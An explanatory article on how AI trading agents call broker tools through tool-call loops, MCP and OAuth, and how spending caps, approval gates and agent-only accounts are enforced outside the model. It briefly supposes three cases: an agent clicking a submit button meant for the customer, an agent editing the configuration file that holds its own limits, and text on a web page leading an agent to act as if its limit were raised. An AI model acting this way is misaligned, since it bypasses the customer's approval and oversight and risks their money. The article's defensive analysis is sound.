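# AI agent platforms that call external tools and place real orders: how they work, their controls and their risks

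## What an agent platform is and how a model's text becomes an action

An AI agent platform is software that lets a language model act through other software. A model can use it to search a database, send an email or book a trip. Since the first half of 2026, models have also been able to buy and sell shares in customers' live accounts at several large brokers. The model chooses the actions, and another program, such as a broker's order system, carries them out. The platform gives the model tools, stores its state and applies rules to its actions.

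A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts the model until its continuations are useful, such as an answer after a question or working code after a description of what it should do. On its own, a model cannot connect to a bank or broker or look up today's share prices. Programs reach models, and most other online services, through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. A weather service's API might take the name of a city and return a temperature. A broker's API lets a program place an order, as a person would with the buttons in an app, and returns the order's status.

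An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses the next action until its task is complete. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a system as an agent only if the model controls the sequence of steps. The guide excludes simple chatbots and programs that label reviews as positive or negative, even if they contain a language model, because ordinary code determines what happens next. Under the guide's definition, an agent needs a model, a set of tools, and instructions that define how it should behave.

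The model's text becomes an action through a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Other software then carries out the request.

### The loop

In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, tool use is a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs and outputs look like, and the model picks among them. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out much the same exchange under different field names:

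1. The platform sends the model a request that contains its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each available tool.
2. The model returns a response. If the response includes a tool call, a field marks it as such.
3. The platform reads the call, checks it, and either runs the matching function or passes the request to the service that will.
4. The platform sends the model a new request with the earlier conversation, the model's own call and the result of that call.
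5. The model returns another tool call or a final answer. If it returns a call, the platform goes back to step 3.

Step 4 is necessary because, in the basic form of the loop, the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. The platform has to send the history each time, along with the tool descriptions. OpenAI explains that its system inserts these descriptions into the model's input as text, where they take up part of the limited space and add to the bill.

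The model receives only a tool's description and the results of its calls, never the code behind it. If a broker's description omits that a market order may fill at a worse price than the last quote, the model has only its general training to rely on. OpenAI suggests an "intern test", in which developers ask whether a person could use the function correctly given only the information the model gets. It also loosely advises offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because accuracy falls as the list grows.

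The loop can stop for several reasons, and only some of them mean the task succeeded. The model may produce a final answer, refuse, or reach its output limit. OpenAI also lists errors and a maximum number of turns as common exits. An agent with two orders to place can therefore stop after one. The platform has to detect and handle this, because the loop's ending looks much the same from the outside whether or not the work is finished.

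### "Buy $200 of Ford stock"

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration at Robinhood, a US brokerage app with about 29 million customers. The user names an agent, picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English. One simple instruction was "Buy $200 of Ford stock".

That sentence lacks most of what a broker's order system needs, including a ticker symbol, an account number and an order type. The agent has to supply the missing details, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for customers who connect their own agents, lists tools that would let it do so. Below is one plausible run, which uses Robinhood's tool names but invented arguments, prices and identifiers.

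The model first calls `search` with the word "Ford", which returns the symbol F. It then calls `get_equity_quotes`, which returns a last price of $12.80. At that price $200 buys 15.625 shares, so the model calls `get_equity_tradability` to check whether Robinhood will trade a fraction of a Ford share. It then calls `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings. Each of these calls is one iteration of the loop, although a model can also return several calls in a single response.

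Now the agent can place the order. The description of the tool that does this might look as follows, in the format that OpenAI uses:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "place_equity_order",
  "description": "Place a market order for a US stock, by dollar amount.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "symbol": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Ticker symbol, e.g. F for Ford Motor Company"
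      },
      "side": { "type": "string", "enum": ["buy", "sell"] },
      "dollar_amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["symbol", "side", "dollar_amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

This kind of description is a schema, a formal statement of which fields a request must have and what they may contain. The `enum` line limits `side` to two words. The last lines forbid extra fields and turn on strict mode, which makes the model's output match the schema. The schema has no field for an account number. OpenAI advises developers not to make a model fill in arguments that their own code already has. Here that also improves safety, because if the platform adds the account number itself, the model cannot send the order to a different account.

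The model's response then contains a call like this one. OpenAI's system delivers the arguments as a single encoded string, which appears unpacked here:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_5",
  "name": "place_equity_order",
  "arguments": {
    "symbol": "F",
    "side": "buy",
    "dollar_amount": 200
  }
}
```

The model's call is only text in the platform's memory until another program acts on it, so no order has been placed yet. The platform's code can look up the function, check that the arguments fit the schema, and forward the order to the broker. It can also compare the amount with a daily maximum, hold the order until a person approves it, or reject it. Because separate software decides whether to execute the order the model proposed, a broker or customer can put controls between the proposal and its execution.

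The schema check catches only malformed calls. A call to buy $2,000 of Ford would pass even if the customer had asked for a different amount, because the field requires only a number. An order for the wrong company would also pass if the ticker were valid. To catch either mistake, a person or a program has to compare the call with what the customer asked for.

Suppose the order passes. The broker's reply goes back to the model with the same identifier, so that the model can match the result to the request:

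```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_5",
  "output": {
    "order_id": "ORD-1001",
    "status": "accepted",
    "symbol": "F",
    "side": "buy",
    "dollar_amount": 200
  }
}
```

"Accepted" means that the broker has received the order, which may not have filled yet. A careful agent calls `get_equity_orders`, finds that the order filled at $12.80 for 15.625 shares, and only then reports to the customer. That report is still text generated by the model, so a customer who wants to be sure can check the order in the account's activity record.

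The reply might instead contain an error. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a flag for marking errors, and the error message goes back to the model as input for its next choice. If the message is that the account holds only $150, the agent could ask the customer what to do, buy $150 of Ford, or sell another holding to raise the missing $50. The loop itself doesn't favor asking, so any preference for it has to come from the model's training, its instructions or a rule in the platform.

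Who can check a tool call before it takes effect depends on who runs the code. Anthropic distinguishes tools that the developer's application executes from tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The developer can inspect an order before sending it, but a server-side search has usually finished by the time the application receives anything. When Robinhood opened to outside agents in May 2026, the agent loop ran in the customer's software, and Robinhood received only calls sent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to services. Robinhood also operates the platform around the agents it announced in September, so it has more places to put a check.

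### What a platform adds to a model

A programmer can write the bare loop in a few dozen lines, and most of the engineering in an agent platform goes into what surrounds it. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested the app's built-in agent before release, gives an unusually concrete list of these parts. It describes the agent as a language model from another company, to which Robinhood added tools, "skills", memory and a dedicated trading account for the agent to operate in. The agreement covers a test version, so customers' terms and features may differ.

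Memory makes an agent seem continuous from one conversation to the next. The test version stored information from the tester's account, holdings and earlier conversations, and used it to shape later behavior. A customer's remark in March about liking car makers could affect an order in June, even if the customer had forgotten it. Testers could ask the agent to display its memory file and correct it.

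Schedules let an agent start work without a new prompt from the user. Robinhood let testers create automations that ran as often as once a minute, or when market conditions changed, and could place one or more trades on each run. The customer version, Loops, was still "coming soon" when Robinhood (2026) announced it on September 29. If a badly worded automation bought $200 of Ford every minute, it would try to spend $78,000 over a regular 390-minute US trading session, unless the account's balance or some other limit stopped it sooner.

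Some platforms divide work among several agents, and OpenAI's guide describes two ways to do this. In the manager pattern, one agent keeps control and calls the others as if they were tools. For example, a manager might send a research agent to read Ford's latest results and an order agent to prepare the trade, then combine their answers. With handoffs, an agent transfers the whole task, including the conversation, to another agent and stops working on it. OpenAI recommends getting as much as possible from one agent before adding others, because each addition brings complexity. In trading, dividing the work also creates a risk that the guide does not discuss. When an order agent works from a research agent's summary, that summary can leave out a qualification such as "only if the price is below $12".

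Platforms also handle retries when a network request fails. Requesting a price again is harmless, but resending an order could buy $400 of Ford instead of $200, because the first order may have reached the broker even though the confirmation was lost. To prevent this, order systems commonly attach a unique identifier to each order and refuse to accept the same identifier twice.

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use and under what conditions. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads data or also changes it, whether its effects can be undone, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake. The platform can then pause before a high-risk call. On that scale, `get_equity_quotes` would be low risk and `place_equity_order` would be high risk. `cancel_equity_order` is harder to rate because it spends nothing,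 but cancelling an order meant to limit a loss can be expensive.

Finally, platforms keep logs. During its test, Robinhood recorded prompts, outputs, the agent's memory and the actions it took. If a customer asks for $200 of Ford and ends up with $2,000, the log lets someone work out whether the customer mistyped, the model produced the wrong figure, or the platform's code changed it.

### How agents differ from older trading programs

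Programs placed orders without human confirmation long before language models existed. A simple one might follow the rule "if Ford falls below $12, buy $200". Given the same prices, it places the same orders every time. Its owner can test it on ten years of past prices before risking any money, and can later find the line of code that caused a trade. But the program responds only to what is in its rule, so it would still buy if Ford fell below $12 because the company had just announced a disastrous recall.

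An agent can read about the recall. OpenAI makes a similar comparison for payment fraud, likening a traditional rules engine to a checklist and an agent to an experienced investigator who notices suspicious patterns that break no explicit rule. OpenAI sells agents and gives no figures to support the analogy. Still, an agent can take in news, filings and loosely worded instructions, which fixed rules handle badly.

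An agent is less predictable than a program that follows fixed rules. The same instruction can lead a model to make different calls on different runs, and a test on past data is less informative when the model may have read about those years in training. The result also depends more on the customer's wording. For example, no simple rule can express an instruction to buy $200 of Ford stock "if the reaction to the recall looks overdone", and the customer who gives it has very little idea in advance of what the agent will count as overdone.

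The older approach is still better for many tasks. OpenAI tells developers that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, may be enough unless a task involves difficult judgment, unwieldy rules or a lot of unstructured text. By that standard, the plain Ford order barely needs an agent. A customer could also use an agent to work out a rule, then leave ordinary software to watch the price and apply the rule.

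### Three levels of authority

How much harm a mistaken call can do depends heavily on what the customer has authorized. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, reports on a study by the trade publication Finance Magnates that sorts broker launches into three tiers:

| Level | What the agent may do | What happens to the Ford instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | See the account but not trade in it | The agent reports the price and the available cash; the customer places any order |
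| Human-approved | Draft orders for the customer to sign off | The order waits at an approval gate until the customer accepts it |
| Autonomous | Trade on its own inside a separate account | The order goes to the market without anyone confirming it |

The model can be identical at all three levels. The levels differ in which tools the model receives and what the platform does with a tool call. Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, chose the human-approved level when it connected Claude to customer accounts on June 1, 2026. Every order an agent generates goes to a review tab, where the client must approve it. eToro gives an agent its own funded sub-account, starting at $200, while Public built an agent that proposes workflows for the customer to approve.

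An agent can also have different levels of authority over different accounts. Robinhood's `get_accounts` tool shows an agent all of a customer's Robinhood accounts, but the agent can trade only in its separately funded agent account. It might therefore trade autonomously with $500 but only be able to view the customer's retirement savings.

The level can also change. According to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026), customers who use Robinhood's built-in agents approve each order by default but can turn approvals on or off at any time. Turning them off moves an account from human approval to autonomous execution without changing the model, tools or strategy. Any count of "accounts with human approval" at such a broker therefore describes the default and is little evidence of how many customers have kept it.

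Chmiel reports a Finance Magnates count of at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026. A year earlier, there were almost no packaged products that did this. Besides the firms above, the list includes moomoo, ThinkMarkets, TradeStation, IG Australia and the trading platforms cTrader and TraderEvolution. Nine of the ten launches named Claude as a model that customers could use, five named ChatGPT, three Grok and two Gemini. Interactive Brokers had 4.75 million customer accounts at the time and Robinhood had 27.4 million funded customers, but these figures measure how many people could use an agent, not how many did.

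Actual use is much smaller, and Robinhood has published the most about it. Robinhood (2026) launched a beta version in May that traded only shares. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, and some appeared to be using them mainly for research. By late September the number had passed 150,000, or about 0.5% of the customer base. On the October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was roughly 0.06% of the almost $400 billion Robinhood held for customers.

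Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, which is about 200 uses per account across 150,000 accounts. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, but the tools include price quotes, searches and portfolio lookups. The Ford example used six tools to make one trade, and an agent that only watches a price can make hundreds of calls without trading.

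## How agents are connected to brokerage and payment accounts

A customer's own agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to request quotes and place orders at Robinhood. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). When it released a new version of the standard, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month.

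### One server for every model

An MCP connection has a server and a client. The broker runs the server, a program that offers tools. The client is part of the agent's software, such as Claude Desktop or ChatGPT, and carries messages between the model and the server.

The client begins with a `tools/list` request. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the server replies with each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema for its inputs. The client passes these to the model in whatever format that model's API expects. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request. The Ford order might look like this on its way to the broker, with invented arguments and some required metadata left out:

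```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "place_equity_order",
    "arguments": {
      "symbol": "F",
      "side": "buy",
      "dollar_amount": 200
    }
  }
}
```

The server's reply carries the same `id` as the request. If the account lacks the cash, the reply reports that failure so the model can respond to it. A malformed request, or one for a tool that doesn't exist, produces a different type of error that models are less likely to be able to fix.

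These messages don't depend on which model chose the tool, so a broker can write one server and let each client translate for its own model. Ten brokers and five AI applications would need 50 custom connections to link every pair, but with MCP they need only ten servers and five clients. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives users of Claude, ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor and Grok the same server address, which also works for any other platform that supports MCP. The broker can add tools without waiting for the AI companies, because clients see the new tools the next time they request the list.

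MCP leaves many safety decisions to the broker and the AI application. The standard recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call but doesn't require it. It does require servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize their outputs. The July 2026 version also lets a server answer a call with a question. For example, a broker's server could ask the customer to confirm the Ford order, and the client would then resend the call with the answer attached.

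### Logging in without sharing a password

The agent also needs permission to use the customer's account. MCP makes authorization optional, though a broker could hardly do without it. The standard method is OAuth, which lets one service act for a user at another without learning the user's password. The procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. The client contacts the broker's server without credentials. The server refuses the request and tells the client where to find the login system.
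2. The client opens the broker's login page in the customer's browser. The customer logs in there and approves the access.
3. The broker sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it generated before the login, so a thief who intercepts the code alone can't use it.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

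An access token is a string that the server accepts as proof of permission. The customer types the password only on the broker's page, so the agent platform never receives it. The model doesn't need to receive the token either, because the client adds it after the model chooses a tool. The broker may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens when old ones expire. A scheduled agent can then keep working without a new login each time.

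Each token's scope defines what it permits. A broker might define one scope for reading balances and another for placing orders. If a client with read-only access tried to buy Ford shares, the server would refuse and name the missing scope, and the client could send the customer back to the login page to approve it. The server can also list only the tools that the token covers. Robinhood's and Interactive Brokers' help pages describe permissions in ordinary language instead of naming scopes, so customers can't easily check how narrow their tokens are.

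A token works only at the server it was meant for, but anyone who copies it can use it there until it expires or the broker revokes it. Security therefore depends on how the token reaches the platform and how the platform stores it. At Interactive Brokers, the customer finds the broker in the AI application's directory and logs in through the broker's own screen. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* says that login credentials never reach the AI platform and that customers can revoke access at any time. Users of the trading platform cTrader instead generate a token in the settings and paste it into their AI application, Finance Magnates reports. This also protects the password, but the customer can paste the token into the wrong window or leave it in an unprotected file.

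Some agent platforms add their own restrictions. Gumloop, which connects to Robinhood through OAuth, lets users switch off individual tools. A user could disable `place_equity_order` and keep the tools that read prices. That would stop the Gumloop agent from trading, but it wouldn't necessarily change what the OAuth token permits, so someone who stole the token might still be able to place orders.

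### What a connected agent can read and do

Robinhood and Interactive Brokers both confine unattended trading to a separate agent account, which Interactive Brokers calls an AI Partition. Interactive Brokers added the partition recently, and its standard connection still requires clients to approve every order.

| | Robinhood | Interactive Brokers |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | All of the customer's Robinhood accounts, with account numbers, positions, balances, order history and watchlists | Account data that the client authorizes, including positions, balances and activity |
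| Orders in the customer's other accounts | None | The agent drafts instructions; the client reviews and submits them |
| Orders without approval | In the agent account | In the AI Partition, for eligible clients |
| What the agent can trade without approval | Only shares at the May 2026 launch, with more products planned | Stocks and stock options, without margin, short selling or fractional shares |

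Because brokers' product rules differ, the same instruction can produce different trades at different brokers. With Ford at $12.80 a share, an agent can fill the $200 order exactly at Robinhood, which sells fractions of a share. An agent in an Interactive Brokers partition would have to buy 15 whole shares for $192 and leave $8 in cash.

Robinhood's wide read access lets an agent look for concentration across a customer's portfolio, and Robinhood (2026) suggested at launch that customers ask their agents to do this. If a customer held $40,000 of Ford in a retirement account, an agent that could see only its own $500 might buy more Ford without detecting the concentration.

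The same access exposes far more information than the agent needs for most trades. A separate account limits how much money the agent can lose by trading, but not what it can reveal about the customer's other accounts. Robinhood also warned that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment and comes under the provider's terms. Disconnecting the agent stops new reads, but the provider may still have the data it already received. Interactive Brokers gives agents similarly detailed information, including transactions, profit and loss, available margin and measures of risk.

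### Agents that use the website instead

Some agents can also reach an account without MCP by operating a web browser, where they read the page and click its buttons. If the customer is already logged in to a broker's website, such an agent can use the open session.

Interactive Brokers warns that linking browser-based agents gives them "full control of your account, without any controls or limits." This makes sense for agents that work outside the broker's official connection, because the broker builds its limits into that connection. Read literally, the warning covers every AI provider that a customer links, which would contradict the restrictions the company describes on the same page.

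An agent on the official connection can do only what the server's tools allow. Robinhood's published list, for example, has no tool for withdrawing money or changing the customer's address. A broker's website usually has buttons for both. If an agent clicks them in the customer's own session, the broker may have no reliable way to tell that the customer didn't.

Approval can fail in the same way, because a browser agent could draft an order at Interactive Brokers and then click the submit button meant for the customer. Revoking the MCP token wouldn't stop the agent, because the agent never used one. The customer would have to end the browser session, and change the password if the agent had learned it.

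Unofficial connectors carry a related risk, because a customer who uses one has to trust whoever wrote the code as well as the broker and the AI company. Developers had published open-source servers that connected AI agents to cTrader accounts before cTrader's owner released its own, according to Finance Magnates.

### An open platform with a review-only mode

Agentic Trading Lab is a research and education platform that people can also run on their own servers. According to its *Overview*, it accompanies a survey of more than 130 papers on trading agents. Users can test an agent on past prices or with simulated money, and can connect it to a real Robinhood account.

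Agentic Trading Lab's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes a version of the login with extra safeguards. After the customer approves access at Robinhood, the platform creates a single-use code that lasts ten minutes. Only the user who started the process can redeem it, so one user can't attach another's brokerage account, whether accidentally or deliberately. The platform encrypts the tokens it stores, and it stores none if the operator hasn't supplied an encryption key.

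In a live run, the platform first reads the user's portfolio and buying power and fetches current quotes. The model proposes orders, ordinary code checks them against fixed rules, and the platform sends those that pass to Robinhood for review. It then places them only if the user has enabled live trading for that agent and the server's operator has turned on execution.

Order execution is off by default. In this review-only mode, the platform works with the user's actual holdings and completes every step except placing the orders, which it records as skipped. The user can see what the agent would have bought or sold that day without risking any money. They learn less about what would happen after an order was placed, because the agent never has to deal with one that fills at a bad price or only in part.

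With the default settings, the Ford order would probably fail. The platform fetches quotes only for stocks the customer already holds and for the 30 companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which doesn't include Ford. It rejects any order it can't price. If the customer already held Ford stock, the default spending cap would cut the $200 order to $25, or about 1.95 shares.

The platform allows each account one live run at a time. A program that starts runs through the platform's API can also attach an idempotency key, a unique identifier like those order systems use to catch duplicates.

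### How a timeout can buy the shares twice

Suppose the $200 order reaches the broker, which buys 15.625 shares of Ford, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent platform reports a timeout, exactly as it would if the order had never reached the broker.

MCP doesn't show which of these happened. In the July 2026 version, a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client has to resend it with a new request ID (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). The Ford order sent as request 41 might be resent as request 42, so the broker can't use the request ID to spot the repeat. Akuma (2026) also cautions in *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* that the new version doesn't make actions with side effects safe to retry.

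An idempotency key stays the same on both attempts. The table follows the order at a constant price of $12.80:

| Event | Without a key | With the same key on both attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The platform sends the order | The broker buys $200 of Ford | The broker buys $200 of Ford and stores the key with order ORD-1001 |
| The connection drops | The platform sees a timeout | The platform sees a timeout |
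| The platform tries again | The broker buys another $200 of Ford | The broker finds the key and returns ORD-1001 |
| Final position | 31.25 shares for $400 | 15.625 shares for $200 |

If the account had started with $300, the broker would reject the duplicate order for lack of cash. But the agent might then tell the customer that the purchase had failed, even though the account already held the shares.

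The platform has to create an order's idempotency key before the first attempt and save it for retries. If it generates a new key for each attempt, the broker treats the retry as a separate order. Building the key from the order's contents doesn't work well either. A customer who wanted to buy $200 of Ford every Monday would get only the first purchase, because every later order would have the same key.

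tianpan.co's *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026) recommends leaving the key to the ordinary code around the tool, which runs on every call and behaves the same way each time. A language model is a poor choice for the job. Munjal, in slides for an MCP developer conference, points out that a model may phrase its arguments differently on a retry. After the timeout it might ask for 15.6 shares of Ford instead of $200 worth, and a broker that compared the two orders would see no duplicate. This makes the surrounding code harder to write as well. If the platform reports the timeout to the model and the model issues a new call, the code has to connect that call to the original order, or it will attach a new key.

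An idempotency key also works only if the receiving service honors it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, includes a test tool that posts to four social networks. The tool accepts a key, but only one of the networks honors it. Robinhood's public list describes `place_equity_order` only as "Place an equity order", which doesn't show whether the tool accepts a key. Agentic Trading Lab's key applies to the request to start a run, so it can keep a user's program from starting the same run twice. The documentation doesn't describe similar protection if a confirmation is lost between the platform and Robinhood.

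MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, meaning repeated calls have no further effect. Munjal notes that nothing checks whether the label is true. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP." The article adds that MCP's new way of pausing for an answer also causes a retry, because the client resumes by sending the call again. A confirmation step could therefore produce a duplicate order on a badly written server.

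Where no key is available, the platform can check whether the action succeeded before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests a small program that, after an uncertain result, looks for the intended outcome and repeats the action only if that outcome is missing. In the tests, the program improved reliability without any change to the model. For the Ford order, the platform would call `get_equity_orders` and look for the purchase.

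An agent that checks the order list before retrying can still be misled if the list is slow to update. One of the social networks in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* can take three minutes to show a new post. If a broker's list had a similar delay, an agent that checked after ten seconds would find nothing and buy again. The study gave some agents written rules telling them to allow for known delays and never to repeat an irreversible action without confirming that the earlier attempt had failed. If they couldn't confirm it, they were to ask a person or report the result as uncertain. For most $200 purchases, it is better to wait for the customer to look at the account than to risk buying twice.

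### Card numbers and private keys

A brokerage token works only at the broker, which can refuse a request. Agents that shop or move cryptocurrency often hold credentials that work in many more places.

Robinhood's credit card for agents runs through a separate MCP server. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card*, the agent has to reach a merchant's checkout page by other means, get a card number from Robinhood and enter it, because the server doesn't search for products or place orders with shops. The number belongs to a virtual card that the customer can delete without replacing the main card (Fortune, 2026). The customer either approves each purchase or sets a monthly limit. Stripe and Ramp, two payment companies, also offer virtual cards for agents.

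The card connection gives the agent access to much less information than the trading connection. The agent can see the virtual card's number, settings and transactions, but nothing else at Robinhood. But many merchants will accept that number, so a fake shop that obtained it could try to charge the card until the customer noticed and deleted it, or until the charges reached the monthly limit. The limit also doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong item at a low price. If a customer asks for a durable dog toy and the agent buys a flimsy one for $25, the payment looks normal.

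Cryptocurrency can give an agent more direct control. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a model can control a wallet's private key or receive authority to sign transactions. A private key is a secret number that authorizes transfers from the wallet. Anyone who copies it can move everything the wallet holds, and usually no company can cancel the key or undo the transfer. If the key leaks, the owner's best response is to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. The owner can limit the potential loss by giving the agent a wallet that holds very little.

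### Protocols for payments between programs

Several new protocols let an agent pay for purchases, such as a single set of market data, as part of its exchange with the seller's software. The agent doesn't have to open an account with the seller or enter a card number.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, started x402, a protocol that puts the payment inside an ordinary web request. The agent requests data, and the server answers with status code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions that software can read. The agent then authorizes the payment and repeats the request. If the reply is lost after the agent pays, an agent that starts over with a new payment can pay twice.

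The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), from Stripe and the payments blockchain Tempo, also uses code 402. The server sends a challenge, the agent returns a credential that authorizes the payment, and the server replies with a receipt. An agent making many small payments can put money in escrow once and then sign a voucher for each use, so each payment doesn't need its own blockchain transaction. MPP also works for MCP tools, so a server could charge an agent for each tool call.

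The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) runs on top of existing payment systems, including conventional ones. An agent specifies a payment intent, which is a machine-readable description of the desired result. The agents on both sides can negotiate over the intent before committing to a transaction.

These protocols were at very different stages in early 2026. Mao and colleagues considered MPP the most operationally mature of the agent payment protocols they assessed, because it was live on Tempo's blockchain and had a documented API. Coinbase had begun deploying x402, and a growing range of software supported it, but it had no formal standard. They classed AP2 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation.

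A valid credential under any of these protocols shows that the agent was authorized to pay, but not that the customer wanted this particular purchase or that nobody had tricked the agent into making it. Mao and colleagues conclude that current agent payment protocols leave gaps in authorization and propose checks outside the protocols to fill them.

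## Limits enforced outside the model

If a customer writes "never spend more than $500" in an agent's instructions, the platform adds that sentence to the model's input, and the model will probably follow it most of the time. But it might treat $500 as the limit for each order when the customer meant the total. It might add up its purchases incorrectly, or start a scheduled run with no record of previous runs. Text on a web page might also cause it to act as if the customer had raised the limit.

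Suppose the customer instead puts $500 in a separate account that can't borrow. The agent has spent $480 and sends an order for another $200 of Ford stock. The broker's software compares the order with the remaining $20 and rejects it, even if the model has miscalculated its budget. This is a hard limit, which ordinary software enforces outside the model and nothing the model writes can change. Robinhood's credit card for agents also has a spending limit that only the customer can set.

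Instructions and hard limits can look alike in a broker's documentation. eToro's *Agent Portfolio Skill*, a file of directions for customers' agents, contains both. The instructions are to ask for approval before each trade by default and to leave at least three seconds between trade requests. The hard limit is on eToro's servers, which accept 20 trade requests in any minute and return an error for any more. An agent that ignores the three-second spacing runs into that limit. But the agent's key is enough to place an order, and the file describes no server check that would stop the agent from skipping the approval step.

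Whether a limit holds also depends on where the software runs. In *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, Inskip (2026) compared seven US brokers' connections for the review site StockBrokers.com and gave credit only for bad orders that the broker itself rejects. Two of those brokers, Webull and tastytrade, offer a server that runs on the customer's own computer and keeps the account credentials in a configuration file. A coding agent on the same computer may be able to edit that file, or read the credentials and contact the broker directly. The server's caps are hard limits only if the agent can't access the files that define them.

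### Tools, arguments and gateways

The first limit on an order is the list of tools the agent can call. Webull has a read-only mode that disables its trading tools, so an agent can fetch a price for Ford but can't buy the stock. Inskip reports that tastytrade's read-only mode withholds 14 tools that make changes and also refuses calls to them. The refusal is necessary because a client could still call a tool that isn't on the list, perhaps using a name saved from an earlier session.

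Claude Desktop, like Gumloop, lets customers restrict individual tools. A customer who has connected Interactive Brokers can let each action run without approval, require approval for it or block it. A second application connected to the same account needs its own settings.

Limits can also apply to the values inside the call. A schema can restrict an order to buying or set a maximum dollar amount, and the server can reject any call outside those bounds. Webull lets customers supply a whitelist of the only symbols the agent may trade. This catches some wrong-company errors that a schema check would miss. For many years the ticker FORD belonged to Forward Industries, a small maker of carrying cases, while Ford Motor Company traded as F. An agent limited to F, GM and TM couldn't have bought Forward Industries by mistake, though it could still have bought General Motors instead of Ford.

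tastytrade checks that the order an agent previews is the order it sends. Its server simulates the order and returns a token that works for 60 seconds and only for that exact order, so an agent can't preview one share and then buy a thousand. The same agent requests the token and uses it, however, so an agent that wrongly previews a thousand shares can go on to buy them.

Companies that run many agents often want one set of rules for all of them. They can use a policy gateway, a program between the agents and the services they call, which checks every tool call before passing it on. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, has a gateway of this kind. Developers write its rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. A rule for share purchases might look like this in simplified form, with amounts in whole dollars:

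```
permit (principal, action == Action::"place_equity_order", resource)
when {
  context.input.side == "buy" &&
  context.input.dollar_amount <= 500
};
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. If this were the only rule, the gateway would allow the $200 Ford order and reject a $2,000 purchase, a sale or a cancellation. Developers can also write `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`. A company could forbid all trading during an incident without editing the rules that normally allow it.

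This rule checks each call separately, so it would allow ten orders for $200 of Ford. To enforce "never spend more than $500" as a total, a program has to keep a running sum and supply it to the rule. The program also has to handle simultaneous orders. If $300 remains and two agents each ask to spend $200, both requests pass when the program checks them before recording either one. To prevent this, it has to reserve the first $200 as part of the check.

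A gateway can enforce limits only on the calls that go through it. An agent that holds the broker's access token can call the broker directly. It is safer for the gateway to hold the token and attach it to approved calls, so that the agent never has a working credential.

### Interactive Brokers' AI Partition

The broker usually enforces the remaining limits. Interactive Brokers combines several of them in its AI Partition, the agent account it opened to qualified clients on October 21, 2026, according to Inskip.

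The client first moves cash from the parent account into the partition, up to a maximum that Interactive Brokers doesn't publish on its product page. The client can't transfer existing shares. If a client with a $50,000 account transfers $1,000, the agent can buy 78 shares of Ford at $12.80, for $998.40. An order for 79 would fail because it would cost $1,011.20.

Interactive Brokers allows partitions only for non-margin accounts. Margin is money borrowed from the broker against the account's holdings. With it, a $1,000 account could buy $2,000 of Ford and lose twice as much when the price fell. The partition also excludes short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising, while someone who buys a share for $12.80 can lose at most $12.80.

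The broker also excludes penny stocks, which are very cheap shares, usually in small companies. Their prices are easier to manipulate, and the gap between buying and selling prices is often wide. An agent that found a glowing article about an obscure 30-cent stock could not buy the stock inside the partition.

An agent can place four types of order. A market order trades at the best available price, and a limit order sets the worst price the client will accept. A stop order becomes a market order when the price reaches a chosen level, while a stop-limit order becomes a limit order. All four expire at the end of the trading day, so an agent can't place a limit order for Ford on Monday, lose track of it and have it fill on Thursday after bad news. The agent can still use market orders, which offer no protection against a poor price in a fast-moving or thinly traded stock.

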